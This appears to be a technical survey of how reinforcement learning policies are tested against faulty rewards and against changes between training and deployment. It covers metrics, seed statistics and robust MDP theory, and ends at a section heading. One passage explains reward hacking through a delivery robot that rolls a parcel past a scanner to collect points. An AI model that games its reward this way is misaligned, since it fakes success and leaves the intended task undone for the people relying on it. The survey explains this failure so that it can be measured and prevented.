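# Testing the robustness of reinforcement learning policies to reward design and to changes between training and deployment

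## What a policy learns from, and what can differ when it is used

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical feedback on the results of its actions. Its applications include robots, vehicles, games and language models. Training produces a *policy*, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on what the program observes. A policy can score well in training and still fail in use. Researchers who study robustness try to provoke, measure and prevent such failures. To explain what went wrong, they first need to know exactly what the policy learned from.

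### A delivery robot

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent might be a wheeled robot that carries parcels from a loading dock to the offices of a large building. At each step the environment is in some *state*, which includes the robot's position and speed, its battery charge, and the positions of people and doors. The robot can't access all of this directly. It receives an *observation*, such as a camera image and wheel sensor readings, and the policy turns that into an *action*, a speed for each wheel. The environment then moves to a new state. The *transition* dynamics are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and the action, and they depend on things like the grip of the tyres and the walking habits of the staff. Finally, the robot receives a *reward*, a single number.

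Suppose the reward is 10 for a delivery and −0.1 for every step before it. Training aims at the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, $T$ the last step and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The expectation averages over starting positions, chance events and any randomness in the policy. With $\gamma=0.99$, a delivery after 20 steps yields a return of about 6.36 and one after 60 steps yields about 0.94, so training strongly favours short routes.

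Some things a designer would rather limit than trade. Let the 20-step route run through a crowded corridor, where the robot bumps into someone on one delivery in ten, and let the 60-step route be empty. A penalty of 5 per bump takes roughly 0.5 off the short route's expected return (ignoring the discount on the penalty), which leaves it far ahead. The penalty would have to exceed about 54 before the long route won, and that figure moves whenever someone adjusts the delivery bonus or the price of time. A constrained problem states the limit directly:

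$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}c_t\right]\le d$$

The safety cost $c_t$ is 1 for a bump and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the *cost budget*. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the general form, with several costs and a separate limit for each.

With $d=0.05$ bumps per delivery, the robot cannot take the crowded corridor every time and stay within the budget. But a policy that takes it with probability 0.5 meets the budget exactly, and on the deliveries when it does, the people in the corridor are no safer than before. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a bound on expected total cost does not make each executed action safe. It adds a run-time check on every action, with a threshold that depends on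 the remaining budget and time. A *shield* is a component that checks actions in this way and blocks or discourages those it predicts to be unsafe.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both expected return and expected cost under the true dynamics, which the learner does not know. A robot that stays within a limit of 0.05 bumps in a simulator may well exceed that limit in a building where people walk faster than the simulated ones.

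### Learning by acting and learning from records

In online training, the current policy drives the robot, real or simulated, the learning algorithm updates the policy from what happened, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the policy collects no new data during training. In the set-up described by Levine, Kumar and colleagues in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), someone collects a dataset once, with a possibly unknown "behaviour policy", and training uses only that dataset. The new policy first acts in the environment when it is deployed. This approach is useful because trial and error is expensive with robots and dangerous with cars or patients, while records of past operation often already exist.

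Learning offline removes a way to correct mistakes. Suppose the learner overestimates the value of a shortcut through the mail room. Online, the robot would drive there and get stuck, and the poor return would lower the estimate. Offline, the robot never makes the trip, and the learned policy favours the shortcut because the estimate is still too high. Offline learning therefore depends heavily on *coverage*, which is how well the dataset includes the states and actions that the learned policy would visit. A common defence is *pessimism*, which assigns low value to states and actions with little data. Safety limits also become harder to meet. In the offline constrained problem of *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner has to find a policy that respects the cost limit from the recorded trajectories alone.

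In both online and offline training, the reward in these formulas is only what the designer managed to write down. The *true reward* measures what the designer actually wants, for example that each parcel reaches its addressee undamaged. The *proxy reward* is what the policy trains on, such as 10 points whenever a scanner at an office door registers a parcel. In ordinary practice, nobody has a formula for the true reward. Experimenters build tasks where they do have one, keep it out of training, and use it to grade the trained policy.

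### Three explanations for a missing parcel

Suppose the robot goes into service and parcels fail to arrive. There are at least three quite different explanations.

The reward may have been wrong from the start. In this case, the robot has learned to roll a parcel back and forth past the scanner, collecting 10 points each time. This is *reward hacking*, in which the proxy reward rises in a way that lowers the true reward. Some definitions are stricter and require the true reward to fall below that of a *reference policy*, a known and acceptable policy such as the one the building's human operators followed. Nothing about the building has changed, and more training of the same kind would reinforce this behavior.

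Alternatively, the reward may be fine but the environment may have changed since training. The robot delivered reliably in its *nominal environment*, the unaltered one in which it trained, but the cleaners have since waxed the floors and it slides past its turnings. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a policy trained in an idealised nominal environment can fail catastrophically after even small changes in the task, or under deliberate disturbance. One precaution is *domain randomization*, which means training across many randomly varied versions of the environment, but this gives the robot practice on slippery floors only if friction is one of the properties varied.

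A policy can also fail because its training data didn't cover the situation. Suppose the robot learned offline from the logs of human operators who almost never used the ramp by the east stairs. The learned policy sends it down the ramp, where it tips over. The ramp's slope hasn't changed, and the reward function would have scored a fall correctly, but the logs contained no falls.

The three failures look alike from the outside, but different tests distinguish them. Grading the policy by the true reward in the nominal environment exposes the scanner trick, but the robot that slides on wax gets full marks on that test. The robot that tips over fails even in the unchanged building, though a policy trained online there with the same reward can learn to avoid the ramp. The scanner trick calls for a better reward, the sliding for training on more varied floors, and the tipping for more logs or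 more caution about the ramp.

Real cases can mix these causes. A proxy that rewards speed but omits courtesy does little harm in an empty building and much more in a crowded one, so a change in the environment can expose an error that was already in the reward. *Goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one, also does not fit under a single cause. If every parcel in training went to an office with a blue door, "go to the addressee" and "go to the blue door" earned the same reward. The difference appears only when a parcel is addressed elsewhere and the robot still navigates competently to the blue door.

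### Five components that can change

The phrase *distribution shift* covers several of these situations at once. Broadly, it means any difference between the conditions or data a policy learned from and those it meets later. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the literature uses it inconsistently, and they propose a narrower definition based on how a single step of interaction comes about. They write the joint probability of state $s$, observation $o$, action $a$, next state $s'$ and reward $r$ as a product:

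$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

Each factor has its own mechanism. The state counts as a separate factor only at the start of an episode, because the transition dynamics produce every later state. This leaves five components that can change.

| Component | Factor | A change the robot might meet |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | $p(s_0)$ | Trips start in the basement instead of at the dock |
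| Observation mechanism | $p(o\mid s)$ | Someone knocks the camera askew |
| Policy implementation | $p(a\mid s,o)$ | Engineers compress the network to fit a cheaper chip, and its choices alter slightly |
| Transition dynamics | $p(s'\mid s,a)$ | The cleaners wax the floor |
| Reward mechanism | $p(r\mid s,a,s')$ | The building manager starts charging for use of the lift |

Under this definition, a shift is a change in the joint distribution for the same policy parameters, and it requires a change in at least one of the five mechanisms. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the observations change from moment to moment, but there is no shift. If the rule changes so that the obstacles start to move at random or two cells at a time, the transition dynamics have shifted.

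Of the three explanations for the missing parcel, only the waxed floor appears in the table. A reward that was wrong from the start is the same function in training and deployment, so it is not a shift in the reward mechanism. The ramp that nobody logged is not a shift either.

Wibowo and colleagues also separate what changes from when it changes. The literature calls a change between training and use out-of-distribution generalization, as when a robot trains on dry floors and starts work on waxed ones. It calls a change during operation non-stationarity, as when cleaners wax the floor after the robot has started work. Both can happen. The timing matters because a robot that is still learning when the change occurs has a chance to recover, and the taxonomy includes a score for how well it recovers.

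It can be difficult to tell which component changed from the robot's inputs alone. In an example from the same work, an agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera is mirrored, so it still observes "left" with probability 0.7. Both the starting position probabilities and the camera have changed, but the difference can't be detected until the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way. Experimenters avoid this problem by making the change themselves. For a robot already in service, identifying which component caused poor performance remains an open problem.

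The boundaries also depend on modelling choices. In this scheme, repainted walls count as a change of initial states, lights that flicker during a trip as a change of transitions, and a tilted camera as a change of observation, although an engineer might call all three "visual". Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, instead sort uncertainty by observations, actions, transitions and rewards. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark, keep those four headings and add latency and changes in the meaning of a scene, on the grounds that no single component represents these cleanly. Chen and colleagues classify noise between the robot's command and its motors as an action shift, while Wibowo and colleagues classify it as a transition shift. Because the same experiment can have different labels,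 a reader who compares results across papers has to check what the experimenter changed.

### A mismatch without a changed world

Suppose the human operators took the ramp on 2 trips in 100 and the learned policy takes it on 80. Much of the offline literature would call this a distribution shift, because it changes the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) defines distribution shift as the gap between the state-action pairs in the dataset and those the evaluated policy would produce. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) contrasts this with ordinary supervised learning, where training and test examples come from the same distribution. In offline reinforcement learning, the data come from states the old policy visited, which may not be the states that matter for the new policy.

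So the mismatch comes from learning itself. Any policy that improves on the operators by acting differently will produce some of it, even if the building hasn't changed. That is why Wibowo and colleagues classify it as a coverage problem and not as a shift in any of their five components, and why they leave a joint treatment of the two to future work. The distinction matters in practice because more logs from the same building can close a coverage gap but can't correct for a shift. If a robot's floor has been waxed since its logs were recorded, more logs from before the waxing won't help and may even hurt, because they all record the old friction.

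### Robust to what, how much, and by which measure

Hornischer (2026) notes that "robustness" in AI usually refers to some form of immunity to distribution shift, and adopts a definition in which some target, such as performance in use, stays relatively stable under specific interventions on something else. Under this definition, "the robot is robust" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the target, the interventions, or what they change.

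*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), a paper on agents built from language models, fills them with three numbers. The largest disturbance allowed is $\delta$, the tolerated loss of return is $\epsilon$, and the tolerated probability of a larger loss is $\beta$. A policy qualifies if

$$\Pr_{\xi}\left[J(\pi^{\xi})<\bar{J}-\epsilon\right]\le\beta$$

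where $\xi$ is a disturbance drawn at random from those of size at most $\delta$, $J(\pi^{\xi})$ is the return under that disturbance and $\bar{J}$ is the average return over all of them. A stricter version allows no exceptions at all. For the robot, the claim might read: with floor friction up to 30 percent below normal, the return drops more than 1 point below its average in at most 5 percent of cases.

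The baseline $\bar{J}$ is an average over disturbed conditions, so a robot that never leaves the dock, and whose return is equally bad on every floor, satisfies the definition perfectly. Stability therefore has to be judged together with the level of performance. A fall in return can also mislead, since a waxed floor may slow down even the best possible policy. *Regret*, the gap between a policy's return and the best return possible in the same environment, accounts for this. If the robot's return falls from 6.36 to 4.0 on wax, where no policy could get more than 4.2, most of the loss is due to the floor.

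Many robust methods look for the policy with the highest worst-case return over a prescribed set of environments, instead of the highest average return. Their robustness claims therefore depend on how large that set is. *Severity*, how far a test condition departs from the nominal environment, has no common scale across components, so nobody can say how many degrees of camera tilt equal a 30 percent loss of grip. For this reason, Chen and colleagues record for each test where the disturbance enters, which factor it alters, how it is generated, how large it is and how it varies over time.

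The results support making these distinctions. In the same benchmark, the kind of shift that a method was designed to withstand did not reliably predict where it performed best. Wibowo and colleagues found in a small grid world that the ranking of three standard learning algorithms depended on which component they changed. They also sorted eleven published test protocols into their scheme, chosen as illustrations rather than systematically. None of the eleven altered the observation mechanism or the policy implementation, so a delivery robot could pass all of those tests and still fail after a knock to its camera.

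## Measurements that reveal a fragile policy

To test a trained policy, an experimenter usually freezes it, runs it for many episodes in each of several conditions, and averages the returns for each condition. Let $J(\pi;e)$ be the average for policy $\pi$ in condition $e$, where $e_0$ is the nominal environment and $e_1,\dots,e_K$ are the altered ones. Publications usually report only one or two numbers computed from these averages, and the same policy can look robust by one number and fragile by another.

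All of these measurements require a policy that can be run safely and a reward worth maximizing. If running the policy is too dangerous, off-policy evaluation estimates its return from logs. If the reward is in doubt, experimenters grade the policy with a true reward, compare reward functions directly, or score one policy on many sampled rewards.

### The mean, the worst case and the tail

In an invented example, two delivery robots get a score from 0 to 100 on each of ten floor surfaces, the first being the nominal dry floor. Policy A takes corners fast. It scores 95 on nine surfaces and 5 on the tenth, which is freshly waxed. Policy B slows down for corners and scores 84 on all ten.

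| Measure | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal return | $J(\pi;e_0)$ | 95 | 84 |
| Mean over the test set | $\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_k J(\pi;e_k)$ | 86 | 84 |
| Worst case | $\min_k J(\pi;e_k)$ | 5 | 84 |
| Mean of the worst fifth | average of the two lowest scores | 50 | 84 |

The nominal return, the number most often reported, covers only one of the ten floors. The mean includes the waxed floor, but the nine good results outweigh the bad one. The mean also weights every floor equally, as if the robot would meet fresh wax on one trip in ten. If wax is rarer, A's true average is even better, and whether A is acceptable depends on what happens when the robot slides.

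The worst case puts B far ahead, but it depends on which conditions the experimenter included. Without the waxed floor, A does better than B on every line of the table. If the experimenter added sheet ice as an eleventh floor type and both policies scored 3 on it, they would have the same worst case. The worst case is also noisy, since each score is estimated from a limited number of episodes, and the lowest of several such estimates tends to fall below the true minimum.

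The last line is a *conditional value at risk*, the mean of the worst fraction of outcomes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends reporting worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks and defines this one for a loss $L$, such as a constraint cost:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\rho}(L)=\mathbb{E}\left[L\mid L\ge q_{\rho}(L)\right]$$

Here $q_\rho(L)$ is the value that the loss stays below with probability $\rho$, so $\rho=0.8$ gives the mean of the worst fifth of losses. For scores, where low is bad, the average covers the lowest values instead. It varies less than the minimum because it averages several results, but the evaluator has to choose what fraction to include. In the example, B scores higher when the average covers the eight worst surfaces or fewer, and A scores higher when it covers nine or more.

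Returns also vary between episodes in a single condition. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2024) gives the example of two robots with the same expected return, one that cooks a superb breakfast 85 percent of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, and one that cooks a decent breakfast every day. To distinguish such policies, the paper proposes a lower confidence bound, $P_\pi-\alpha\sigma_\pi$, where $P_\pi$ is the average return, $\sigma_\pi$ is its spread over repeated episodes, and $\alpha$ reflects how much the user dislikes spread. On a simulated four-legged robot with noisy actions, policies from an evolutionary method had a spread of 0.87, against 119 and 108 for two standard algorithms. The steadier policies seemed to have a lower average return in exchange, so the choice of $\alpha$ can affect which policy ranks higher.

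For $\sigma_\pi$, Flageat and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the returns from their own median, because a few outliers hardly affect it. But the user may care about those outliers. If the superb breakfasts all score the same, more than half of the returns equal the median, so the measured spread is zero despite the burnt eggs. Policy A's ten scores also have a median absolute deviation of zero, but their standard deviation is 27. Using the standard deviation as the spread, with $\alpha=1$, lowers A's bound to 59, while B's stays at 84.

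### Dividing by a policy's own score

Tasks score performance on different scales, so many papers report the share of the nominal score that a policy retains, $J(\pi;e_k)/J(\pi;e_0)$, or the share it loses. Wibowo and colleagues used published results to compute the share lost by seven methods that learn to drive from images in CARLA, a driving simulator. The altered conditions were three levels of weather and lighting, and roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels in place of highways.

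| Method | Score in training | Easy weather | Medium weather | Hard weather | Changed roads | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 38.37 | 32 | 22 | 23 | 16 | 58% |
| SRM | 92.43 | 90 | 63 | 45 | 13 | 86% |
| PIE-G | 90.08 | 57 | 58 | 22 | 12 | 87% |
| SGQN | 49.18 | 36 | 30 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 87% |
| SVEA | 90.42 | 98 | 65 | 22 | 3.3 | 96% |
| DrQ-v2 | 90.41 | 38 | 8.7 | 3.2 | −0.1 | 100% |
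| CURL | 87.24 | 34 | 4.7 | 1.1 | −2.5 | 103% |

DrQ's largest percentage loss is by far the smallest of the seven methods, but its training score is only 38, while five of the other six score between 87 and 92. In hard weather DrQ loses 40 percent and SRM loses 51 percent, yet SRM still scores 45 to DrQ's 23. In easy and medium weather SRM scores nearly three times as much as DrQ. DrQ has the best raw score on the changed roads, by 3 points, so its small loss isn't purely an artefact of its low training score. But a user who expects bad weather and familiar roads would get a much worse driver by choosing DrQ over SRM. Wibowo and colleagues therefore keep the raw scores in their tables. They call the percentages approximate because they read the training scores off published learning curves.

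Ratios have another problem when a return of zero has no particular meaning. Adding 100 to every episode's return doesn't change the policy's behavior, but a fall from 90 to 45, a loss of one half, becomes a fall from 190 to 145, a loss of less than a quarter. CURL's loss of 103 percent comes from the same problem.

The usual remedy is to measure every method on one scale with fixed end points. Chen and colleagues use

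$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean raw score. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, $R_{\min}$ is the return of a random policy (−20.27) and $R_{\max}$ that of an expert (3234.3). A weak policy then gets a low score even if it never gets worse. The anchors mean different things in different tasks, though. In a lunar-landing task the upper one is the nominal return of a policy trained with an ordinary algorithm, and in a car-racing task it is the threshold for calling the task solved, so 100 is harder to reach in some tasks than in others.

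### Plotting the score against severity

To see whether a policy fails gradually or all at once, an experimenter plots $J(\pi;e_\delta)$ against the severity $\delta$, since a single altered condition can't show this. Chen and colleagues group their conditions into four levels of severity. For gravity on Hopper, the first level multiplies the normal value by 0.9 or 1.1, and the fourth by 0.6 or 1.4.

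Such a curve should include performance under the training conditions. In a set of simulated-hand tasks that Wibowo and colleagues also analysed, a method called VRL3 succeeded in about 90 percent of training episodes but in none once the colors of the scene changed, whether the change was "easy" or "hard". A curve covering only those two levels would be flat and would not show the drop from training.

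Slopes are hard to compare across kinds of disturbance because severity has no common scale. In another benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues examined, a policy for a simulated running robot had a return of 5751 without noise. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the observations cut the return to 901, while adding it to the actions cut the return to 3790. Noise with the same standard deviation can be a stronger disturbance in one case than in the other, so these results don't show that the policy is more fragile to bad sensors than to bad motors.

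### The generalization gap and regret

The *generalization gap* is the difference in return between training and test conditions, $J(\pi;e_{\text{train}})-J(\pi;e_{\text{test}})$. The test conditions may be new levels of the same game or a different simulator. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) trained policies in the physics simulator MuJoCo and tested them in another, PyBullet, and vice versa. It attributes the gap to the difference between the simulators and the sensitivity of the policy. The difference between the simulators is the same in both directions, but the sensitivity depended on training settings such as the learning rate. This dependence was strong for a running robot and almost absent for a simple pendulum.

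Like the robot that never leaves the dock, a policy that fails everywhere looks perfectly stable, with a gap of zero. The gap also charges the policy for any difficulty that no policy could overcome. Regret removes that second error:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi;e)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi';e)-J(\pi;e)$$

The delivery robot that got a return of 4.0 out of a possible 4.2 on the waxed floor had a regret of only 0.2, compared with a gap of 2.36. Regret is hard to measure outside small problems because nobody knows the best possible return. An experimenter can instead use the return of a specialist policy trained on the waxed floor, but if that policy falls short of the optimum, the estimated regret will be too low.

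### Counting episodes within the cost budget

For tasks with a safety cost, a policy's results include both its return and its cost. *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), averages the final policy's cost over 128 episodes and counts the policy as safe if the average is below 25. This average can hide episodes with a high cost. A policy with a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 48 in the other half has an average of 24 and passes.

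The share of episodes within the budget, $\Pr\left[\sum_t c_t\le d\right]$, exposes that policy. Chen and colleagues report it for a robot arm that opens a drawer under fourteen conditions outside the training range, with a budget of 20 per episode for straining its joints. A policy trained with domain randomization and one trained with a method that penalizes uncertain safety outcomes both scored 99.6 percent at opening the drawer, so task performance alone does not distinguish them. The first stayed within the budget in 0 percent of episodes and the second in 84 percent.

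This share counts an episode with a cost of 21 the same as one with a cost of 2,000. The mean cost of the worst episodes shows how severe they are.

### Performance after the change

The measures so far treat the policy as fixed. If the agent goes on learning after a change, how far it falls and how fast it recovers are separate questions. Wibowo and colleagues combine several answers in a *shift adaptation score*. They first rescale performance so that it runs from 0 to 1, then compute

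$$\mathrm{SAS}=\frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1+\dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H}\,(1-\Delta_{\text{rec}})\,(1-Z_{\text{end}})}$$

$Z_{\text{end}}$ is performance at the end of an observation window of length $H$. $Z_{\text{final}}$ is average performance over the window, adjusted partway towards the average before the shift. $T_{\text{rec}}$ is the time until performance, after its lowest point, reaches a fixed target. It is zero if no recovery was necessary and $H$ if the agent never reached the target. $\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ is the increase in performance from the lowest point to the end of the window. Slow recovery lowers the score, but by less if this increase was large or performance was high at the end.

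In the accompanying experiment, three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) learned to reach a goal in a grid world. The experimenters changed one component after episode 250 of 400 and set the recovery target at a 90 percent success rate. When obstacles began to move, DQN scored 0.837, A2C 0.446 and PPO 0.386. When the agent's field of view shifted by one cell, PPO scored 0.733, A2C 0.578 and DQN 0.530. Each score is an average of five runs, and several differences between methods are small relative to the variation between runs.

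The score can be misleading. PPO's success rate before the change was about 73 percent, so to count as recovered it had to do better than it ever had on average. Its recovery time therefore reflects slow learning as well as slow recovery. The adjustment in $Z_{\text{final}}$ can also favor the agent whose performance fell further. After a change in starting positions, DQN averaged 0.553 and PPO 0.593, but DQN got the higher $Z_{\text{final}}$ (0.694 to 0.634) because it had performed much better before the change.

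Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate drop separately, but it barely shows in this experiment. The performance curve is a moving average over 50 episodes, so the first episode after a change can move it by at most 0.02, and no reported drop is larger. The components are more informative than the combined score, and Wibowo and colleagues recommend publishing both.

An earlier proposal, by Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, uses whole performance curves. It starts with three hypothetical agents in steadily worsening conditions. One agent's return stays level, another's declines slowly, and the third's starts highest and ends lowest. All three average 10 over the whole period, so the average cannot distinguish them.

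If the experimenter controls the shift, Fujimoto and colleagues run each trained agent twice with the same random numbers, once with a shift halfway through and once without. The effect is the change in performance in the shifted run minus the change in the undisturbed run, which economists call difference-in-differences. In a deterministic simulator, the undisturbed run shows exactly what would have happened without the shift. If the shifts come at unpredictable times, they instead fit a trend to past performance and extend it over the next 100 episodes with a 99 percent prediction interval. They count one agent as significantly better than another only if its forecast is higher and the intervals don't overlap.

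The two procedures gave conflicting results for A2C and PPO on Atari games with manipulated images. Under constant manipulation, PPO generally lost at least as much as A2C. Under random, intermittent manipulation, PPO had the higher forecasts, although the intervals overlapped in every game except Pong. Part of the conflict may come from the first procedure's ranking rule, which compares each agent with its own undisturbed run. PPO started with higher benchmark scores in every game, so it had more to lose. DrQ's percentages have the same problem. Fujimoto and colleagues also list as a weakness that the method doesn't account for random environments.

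### Seeds, episodes and conditions

A *seed* is the number that fixes the network's initial weights and the random choices made during training. Two seeds usually produce two different policies, so running one policy for 10,000 episodes gives a precise estimate for that policy but almost no information about what the same training method would produce with another seed. An operator about to deploy one particular robot needs many episodes, but a claim that one training method is more robust than another requires results from many seeds.

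Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured how much each source of randomness contributes. The experiment trained a network with memory and one without on 30 seeds each, in a small grid world where the agent has to find a ball, then tested every final policy on 64 maps and repeated the test three times. For $n_s$ seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ repetitions, the variance of the average score is

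$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{n_m}$$

The last term applies only to claims about maps outside the test set. More repetitions shrink only the third term, which was small for the final success rate. With one repetition, reliably detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between the two networks required 11 seeds, and detecting a difference of 5 points required 43. Tripling the repetitions reduced the 43 seeds only to 36.

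By contrast, about 76 percent of the variation in a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task was noise from the test episodes. New random numbers reversed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task would take 93 seeds.

Adding more seeds does not shrink the last term. For the network without memory, differences between the 64 maps alone made any claim about new maps uncertain by about 7 points either way. In a robustness test, the altered environments play the same role as the maps. If ten floors represent every floor a robot might meet and the conclusion is too uncertain, testing on more floors would reduce that uncertainty.

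Measuring a difference precisely doesn't show what caused it. The network with memory outscored one without it by 25 points, but memory may explain only a small part of that lead. A network without memory came within 3.3 points on new maps once it had a similar number of parameters and received the current time step as an input.

When a method is trained with only a few seeds, success on all of them is weak evidence that it will succeed on a new one. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained 50 seeds per method and reports that even when all 50 succeed, the 95 percent interval for the success probability of a new seed runs from 92.9 to 100 percent. By the same formula, five successes out of five give an interval from about 57 to 100 percent. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues uses five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. A policy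 that fails in 5 percent of episodes has a 36 percent chance of completing 20 episodes without failing.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed how much variation between training runs matters for published rankings. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, drew small samples of runs from the results, and recomputed the median score that papers usually reported. The medians varied so much that a reliable estimate required 50 to 100 runs, while papers typically used 3 to 10.

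Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all scores and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median for the same precision. It suits comparisons of typical performance but not tests of robustness, because it discards the lowest scores, where failures appear. Policy A's interquartile mean over its ten floors is 95, which hides its failure. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a performance profile, which plots the share of scores above each threshold. The profile reveals the failure because only 90 percent of A's scores exceed 50, compared with all of B's.

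Their other main recommendation is a *bootstrap* interval. The analyst draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, with repetition allowed, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it relies entirely on the existing runs, and Agarwal and colleagues found that with three runs the intervals were too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as a default and Student's t interval when the data fit its assumptions, because the bootstrap generally needs more data to give a tight interval. Tomilin and colleagues found that their intervals shrank quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and they settled on ten.

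### Choosing settings on the test conditions

Most algorithms have *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that the experimenter picks before training. Suppose that twenty settings all have a true score of 60 and that each measured average has a standard error of 5. The highest of the twenty averages will be about 69 on average, which overstates the true score by 9 points. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studied this bias by running each setting 250 times and repeatedly sampling three of those runs to imitate a typical small experiment. The bias grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of runs, so published results tend to overstate performance most for the algorithms with the most hyperparameters.

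Tuning on the test condition is especially misleading in a robustness test. An experimenter might try twenty friction ranges for domain randomization, keep the one that does best on waxed floors, and report its score on waxed floors. Luck inflates that score, and the policy has also been tuned for a change it was supposed to face unprepared. If the baseline was tuned only on dry floors, part of the robust method's lead comes from this difference in tuning. The simulator-transfer experiments suggest that this part can be large, because the learning rate alone changed the gap considerably for the running robot.

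Reveron-Fonseca's experiment cleanly separated tuning from final testing. It used three seeds only to choose learning rates. The final test used 64 maps that no run had seen. The software blocked access to these maps until the analysis was fixed, and prevented them from being reopened for a different analysis. Two more agents, added after the main result, were tested on the same maps under a separate record, and the paper labels these comparisons exploratory.

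## What can be proved about a wrong reward or a changed environment

Unlike a test, which covers only the conditions an experimenter thought to include, a proof can cover every environment in a set or every policy an agent could follow, but only under its assumptions. Nearly all the results below concern a *Markov decision process* with finitely many states and actions, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the policy sees the state directly. A robot that steers by camera meets these conditions only roughly, so the theorems are more useful for showing what kinds of guarantee are possible than for certifying a particular machine.

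### Planning for the worst environment in a set

Suppose a designer doesn't know the transition probabilities $P$ but can name an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$ that contains them. A robust Markov decision process asks for the policy with the highest return in the worst member of the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;J(\pi;P)$$

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, treats this as a game. The designer picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary sees it and picks the transition probabilities that give the policy the lowest expected return.

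*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that, for an arbitrary set, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. In the proof, the agent has no choices to make and earns a reward only in its starting state. The adversary controls where the agent goes next, within limits, and tries to keep it away from that state for as long as possible. The return reaches its lowest possible value exactly when some tour visits every state once before coming back to the start, and deciding whether a network has such a tour is a classic hard problem. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that finding the best policy is also hard, even for convex sets.

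The usual way out is to assume *rectangularity*: what the adversary picks for one state and action does not restrict what it can pick for any other. The best worst-case value $V(s)$ of each state then satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for computing values:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

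Iyengar's proof works backwards from the last step. The adversary's later choices don't affect the current reward, and its current choice doesn't limit the later ones, so it can minimize the later rewards first. The game then splits into one small problem for each state and action. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) shows that for some statistically motivated uncertainty sets, this recursion takes almost no more computation than the ordinary one.

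The rectangularity assumption can be relaxed very little. Grand-Clément proves that a robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting states and discount factor only if the uncertainty set, once enlarged to include all mixtures of its members, is rectangular across states. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) finds that some other sets work when rewards don't depend on the next state, but that each has a rectangular equivalent that gives the same assessment of every policy.

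### Why large sets give overcautious policies

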